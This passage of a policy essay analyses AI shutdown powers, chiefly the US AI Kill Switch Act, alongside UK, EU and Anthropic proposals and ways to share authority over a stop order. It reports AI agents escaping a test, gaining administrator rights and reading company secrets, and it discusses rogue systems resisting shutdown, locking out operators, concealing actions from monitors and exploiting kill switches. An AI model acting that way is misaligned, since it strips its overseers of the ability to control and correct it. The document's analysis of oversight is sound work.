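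Vermeer considers AI tools more promising but highly speculative. One kind would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power the rogue system needs. Another would find and delete copies of the rogue system. Either kind could also get out of control. The makers could include a kill switch, but the rogue system might discover it and use it.

These harms are a strong argument for arranging a stop in advance. Vermeer expects that cutting the power to a group of data centres would do far less damage than an electromagnetic pulse, if officials can identify the machines involved. But somebody must install the switches and decide who may use them before the emergency, and the order must come before the system copies itself elsewhere. Vermeer also concludes that countries and companies that planned together beforehand would have options that no government could organise alone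 in a crisis.

The paper is a preliminary assessment by one researcher, and nobody can test its estimates for the pulse without setting off a warhead. Gruetzemacher, who also recommends preparing shutdowns in advance, was one of its two peer reviewers, so the agreement between the two sources is not fully independent. The main conclusion doesn't depend on precise figures, because even 15 nuclear explosions would be a far worse way to shut down AI than a power switch.

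Officials would also need to know which system to stop. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants played the senior officials who advise the US president on national security, responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They especially needed to identify who or what was behind the attack. Hugging Face had the same problem in July, when it couldn't tell whose agents had broken in.

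### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) contains the most detailed shutdown power before the U.S. Congress. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it in the House of Representatives on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' role in the Hugging Face break-in. The Act would require the largest AI companies to maintain a way to stop their systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), acting through the cybersecurity agency CISA, order them to use it. The companies would carry out any shutdown themselves, and DHS would not hold a key or a remote control.

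The Act covers an AI system if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others through an online service and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. DHS would have to update these definitions within 90 days of the Act becoming law and every year after that.

A covered company would need to be able to stop the system producing outputs, end all users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. DHS would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the system, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version.

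DHS could order a company to act after a "covered incident", which means any of the following outside structured testing:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended conduct by the system that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
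- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Only the second trigger requires harm. Read literally, the third would cover a customer-service agent that hid one failed refund from its monitoring software. DHS's response would have to be proportionate, which should rule out a full shutdown in such a case, but DHS itself would decide what is proportionate.

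The emergency power is also narrower because officials can use it only after a covered incident has happened. If they learned that a model could easily help someone attack a power grid, they would still have to wait for such an incident. The Act might therefore not have supported the government's June order against Anthropic, which followed the discovery of a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

| Step | Time allowed |
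|---|---|
| Company reports a covered incident to DHS | 15 days after learning of it |
| Company carries out an order | "As soon as practicable" |
| Company asks DHS to reconsider | 48 hours after the order |
| DHS answers | Five days after the request; silence counts as a refusal |
| Company asks a federal appeals court to review the order | 60 days after the order |
| Order expires | No date set |

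The company must obey the order while DHS reconsiders it. It must also preserve the model's weights and activity records, warn users where practicable and confirm that it has complied. DHS must then verify compliance by audit, inspection or similar means, and report the incident and its order to Congress.

The reporting deadline is much too long for an emergency. Under this rule, OpenAI could have reported the Hugging Face break-in as late as 4 August, six days after it shut down the last of the models involved. DHS could act sooner only if it learned of an incident some other way.

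A company that defied a shutdown order could be fined up to $20 million a day, while other violations carry fines of up to $2 million a day. A company that only just meets the revenue test earns about $1.4 million a day from its system, so the larger fine would be a strong deterrent. But a company earning more than $7.3 billion a year from one model could pay the maximum fine every day and still take in money by keeping the model running. DHS could also ask the Attorney General to take such a company to court.

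#### Would the switch have to work?

The Act does not explicitly require the shutdown mechanism to be independent of the company's ordinary controls, secure against attackers or regularly tested. A company could claim that a single administrator page, protected by the same login as its other systems, complies with the Act.

DHS could add stricter conditions when it writes the rules, which are due within 90 days. The only technical standards the Act itself calls for are voluntary and due 90 days after the rules. The required audit takes place after a shutdown order, too late to prevent damage from a faulty switch.

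Another clause weakens the duty further by not counting a technical defect as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This is sensible for a small bug found in a routine test. But a company that never tested its switch could discover during an emergency that it didn't work, repair it three weeks later and argue that it had broken no rule. Compulsory tests at fixed intervals would close this gap, particularly if outsiders chose the dates.

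The Act also doesn't say how a company should confirm that an order is genuine. Someone impersonating a DHS official might get a widely used model switched off. DHS could cryptographically sign each order and include a nonce from the company. Company staff should also have a second way to check an order, such as calling a phone number they already have, in case someone steals the signing key.

#### Systems outside the Act

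Open-weight models are the largest gap. Their developers publish the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. A company that published weights but offered no online service would fall outside the definition of a covered company. Extending the definition would help little, because a developer can't switch off copies on other people's computers. DHS would have to consider how developers release their weights when it updates the definitions.

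New models might also fall outside the Act at first, because the revenue test uses the previous calendar year. Under a literal reading, a model launched in January 2027 could earn billions of dollars that year and not be covered until January 2028. DHS could prevent this by treating successive versions of a model as one technology.

The Act is also a poor fit for the Hugging Face break-in that preceded it. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Ted Lieu's office, says the Act addresses the problems behind the break-in and the Anthropic order. However, Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the break-in began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The Act excludes incidents during structured testing and applies only to systems that companies offer to others.

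DHS might argue that the test exemption ended when the agents escaped, since the Act defines red-teaming, or adversarial testing, as taking place "in a controlled environment". But the exemption also covers "other structured testing", which the Act doesn't define. Congress could remove the doubt by ending the exemption when a system reaches computers outside the test.

#### Progress in Congress

At the end of November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in early January. Otherwise, the sponsors would have to reintroduce it. House Democrats elected Lieu caucus chair on 18 November, so he will help set the House's agenda when the party takes control in January.

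Lieu is also drafting a bill on AI testing, audits and disclosure, according to Broadband Breakfast. The bill could provide the regular tests that the Kill Switch Act lacks. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would have stopped states from adding their own requirements on audits and incident reports. One of its sponsors has since outlined a version that would keep more protective state laws.

### Other ways to assign the power

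*Alex Sobel's amendment*, a Labour MP's proposed change to the UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, would allow regulations that let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or the AI systems in them. The minister could use these "last-resort powers" in an AI security or operational emergency. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* says the powers target a "catastrophic risk" to lives, essential services or national security.

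Closing a data centre would stop both open-weight and commercial models running there, and officials wouldn't need to know which company had developed them. It would also stop every other customer's work in the building. The Liberal Democrat Tim Clement-Jones proposed similar powers in the House of Lords in September as a "vital safety net", according to *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026). British companies would still depend on foreign technology, and a British minister couldn't close a data centre in Virginia that serves British customers.

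The British government tabled its own amendment on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the amendment would help the government understand AI security incidents and prevent them from happening again, with detailed rules to follow after consultation. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes broad powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Such inspections could reveal whether a shutdown mechanism works before anyone needs it.

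Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October 2026, would let the government block a model only after showing a judge that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, whereas under the Kill Switch Act the company would have to stop first and could contest the order afterwards. Requiring a judge's approval first better protects companies against mistaken orders, but a fast-moving system could do serious damage while lawyers collected the evidence.

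Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that the person overseeing their use can interrupt them with a stop button or a similar procedure. That person may notice a fault long before a government does but has no authority over copies of the system in other organisations. The European Commission can also require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it.

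| Proposal or law | Who decides | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | US Homeland Security Secretary | A covered company's AI system |
| Sobel's amendment | A British minister, if regulations grant the power | Data centres, or AI systems in them |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A judge, at the US government's request | A model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The person overseeing the system | One organisation's use of a high-risk system |

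### The case against shutdown powers

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warn that lawmakers have left it "dangerously unclear" who would trigger a kill switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified. The Kill Switch Act names the official who would order a shutdown and the companies it would apply to. It does less to settle when a shutdown would be justified, because its triggers range from a mass-casualty disaster to a concealed action that harmed nobody.

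Some critics think a compulsory switch would make a disaster more likely. The Washington Examiner opinion article *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opens with an AI system that attacks the power grid and changes the passwords on its own servers to lock out its operators. The article calls such scenarios science fiction. A lockout is less far-fetched than that, since OpenAI's agents gained administrator rights over a research cluster in July, and the risk of one is a reason to build a switch that doesn't need those passwords.

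Nvidia objects to remote off commands in chips because attackers could seize them. That objection is weaker against the Kill Switch Act, because the companies would keep control and can already turn off their own services. The danger would grow if every company bought the same shutdown product to satisfy DHS, since one flaw could then expose them all.

Misuse by the government is a more serious concern. *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?* (Charles, 2026) overstates the power when its headline says the Act would let the government shut down AI technology "on a whim". DHS must first find that a covered incident has occurred, and its response must be proportionate. But DHS would judge both points itself and decide the first appeal. An order could stay in force for a week before DHS had to answer the appeal, and an official could threaten an order to pressure a company over an unrelated matter.

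The sponsors reply that the government has already shut down AI models without a law designed for the purpose. Lieu's office says the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" in June. The June order was unpublished for at least part of the time it was in force. A law with defined triggers, a report to Congress and a right of appeal would offer better protection, but only if officials used it, and the Kill Switch Act doesn't stop them from using export law again.

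Even a justified shutdown order could harm people who rely on the model. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises this concern for businesses. The Act requires DHS to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and the use of backup systems when writing the rules, but doesn't require customers to have a backup.

Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, argues that a reliable way to stop AI systems would help companies sell them for more demanding uses. "Brakes are the reason cars go fast," Beall said. The comparison is fair for a company that stops its own faulty product. It is less convincing for a government order, because companies may worry about a shutdown they don't control.

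Lieu's office also cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. This is evidence that the general idea is popular, but a voter could want every model to have an off-switch and still object to letting one cabinet secretary order a shutdown.

### Sharing the authority to stop

Quorum signing could prevent one official from ordering a shutdown alone. The Kill Switch Act requires the Homeland Security Secretary to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, but neither can veto the order. Congress could instead require signatures from any two of the three officials, and companies could reject an order with only one signature.

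If each of the three officials wrongly approved 1 in 20 unjustified orders, and their mistakes were independent, two or more would approve the same unjustified order about 1 time in 140. But all three serve under a president who can dismiss them. If the president wanted to punish a company, they might all sign, and the quorum would offer almost no protection. A judge or an official the president couldn't dismiss would be a more useful second signer.

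Sharing control between countries would offer more protection against misuse by any one government. *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) argues that advanced AI may need international governance because it could affect every country's security. *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment* (Foster, 2025) proposes that countries cooperate on licences for advanced GPUs. Rival governments are less likely to share a motive for an unjustified shutdown, but they may also disagree about a real emergency.

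Requiring more signatures delays a shutdown order. If three officials need 1, 5 and 30 hours to study the evidence, a rule requiring any two signatures allows an order after 5 hours, while a rule requiring all three allows one only after 30. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents read the company's secrets 2 hours and 40 minutes after the security alert, so with those review times even a two-signature order would have come too late to stop them.

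A better arrangement would let one official order a short stop but require approval from others to extend it. For example, the Homeland Security Secretary could stop a system for 72 hours, after which the order would lapse unless a judge agreed to continue it. A mistaken order would deprive users of the system for three days at most, and the Secretary could act in a real emergency without waiting for a hearing.

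Lawmakers would still have to decide what happens to the order if nobody can reach the judge. If it lapses, an attacker could get the system restarted by cutting the court's communications. If it stays in force, one official could keep a lawful service closed until the court could be reached. Naming several substitute judges in different cities would reduce both risks.
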